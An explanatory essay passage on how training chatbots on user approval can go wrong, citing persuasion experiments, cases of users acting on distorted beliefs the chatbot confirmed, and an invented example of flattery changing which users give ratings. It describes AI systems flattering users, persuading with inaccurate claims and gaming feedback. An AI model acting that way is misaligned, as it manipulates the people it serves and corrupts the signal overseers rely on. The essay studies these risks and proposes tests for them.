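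There were signs of actual harm in 0.018% of the December sample, where users had acted on the chatbot's guidance in ways that seemed to conflict with their values. Some had sent messages it drafted and immediately regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Any thumbs-up given when the draft appeared would have come before that regret and so could not have reflected it.

In another 0.048%, users had adopted distorted beliefs and often acted on them, for example by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. Most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret. This is a serious problem for the plan to reward long-term satisfaction, because many of these people might well say yes if a company asked them six months later whether the chatbot had helped them.

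### How far a conversation can move a judgement

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurements of how much a chatbot can shift the opinions users arrive with. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and nearly 19,000 conversations.

In three of the experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. They moved people's agreement 8.3 points more than a chat unrelated to politics did, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

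Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them did not close the gap. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages about as long as the debaters' and made it wait about as long before replying, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, which suggests that much of its advantage came from the amount of information it could supply.

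Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and just as strongly associated with people feeling they had learned a lot. People's sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. A user who honestly rates a chatbot by how much she learned from it may therefore give the developer little information about whether its answers were right.

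In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional canvasser. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The researchers instructed the models to persuade and didn't use the participants' reactions for training, so none of this is an effect of training on feedback. The experiments measure how persuasive the models can be, which indicates how far training could exploit people's judgement, but they don't show that training on approval would make a chatbot use this capability. Persuading a stranger about a policy is also a different task from persuading a user that the chatbot's own work is good.

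When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among those who answered. The researchers could no longer detect the human persuaders' effect, and they detected no effect on a new donation.

This is reassuring about people's lasting opinions but much less so about feedback, because users generally rate a reply soon after reading it, when any influence is strongest. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually receives feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so influence that lasts an afternoon could still affect the next version.

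### Feedback providers whom nobody selected

A developer who hires raters can choose them, train them and pay them to check carefully. Even the readers who had three minutes per question were paid more for correct verdicts. Users of a deployed assistant are unpaid and have no duty to check anything. They also decide whether to leave a rating and come back.

The assistant can influence that last decision. Suppose, in an invented example, that 60 users rate candid replies 8 and flattering ones 4, while another 40 rate candid replies 5 and flattering ones 9.

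| Users who remain | Average for candid replies | Average for flattering replies |
|---|---|---|
| 60 who prefer candour, 40 who prefer flattery | 6.8 | 6.0 |
| 30 who prefer candour, 40 who prefer flattery | 6.3 | 6.9 |

If some early flattery drives away half of the first group, training begins to favour flattery for all the users the assistant can't tell apart. No user has changed their mind and every rating is honest, but the assistant has changed who belongs to the population that provides the feedback.

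There is some evidence that this could happen. The participants in the live chat expected to return more often to the chatbot that took their side. Sharma and colleagues also found that disempowerment potential became more common in user feedback during 2025. They couldn't identify the cause, but one explanation they consider is a change in who was leaving feedback.

Long conversations make a single rating harder to interpret. In the conversations with potential for distorted beliefs, the most common pattern was for users to seek confirmation, receive it and build further claims on it, sometimes over 50 or more messages. By the time a user gives a late message a thumbs-up, the earlier messages have helped shape that user's idea of a good answer. A company could check for this by asking someone outside the conversation to rate the same message and comparing the two ratings, although privacy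 would limit how often it could do so.

Memory extends the problem beyond one conversation. If the assistant remembers what pleased a user last month, and she remembers what it told her, her judgement in a new chat isn't independent of their earlier conversations.

The users' reactions then train the next version, which talks to many of the same people. The experiment with time-limited evaluators did not settle this case. A designer can measure how often paid raters are wrong, train the model and measure again. But on a five-hour cycle the model could change four times in a day, and the first measurement would be out of date before anyone had finished checking it.

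To test whether an assistant has changed how its users judge it, developers could leave one group with an older version for several months while another group uses the updated one, then ask both groups to judge the same replies. If the people who had used the new version were more forgiving of its mistakes, that would be evidence that it had changed their judgment. An ordinary A/B test also has two groups, but its thumbs ratings and usage figures record how each group reacts to its own version, not how both react to the same replies. Keeping some users' reactions out of the training data would not give a clean baseline either, because those users would still talk to the updated assistant, and tricks it learned from other people might work on them too.
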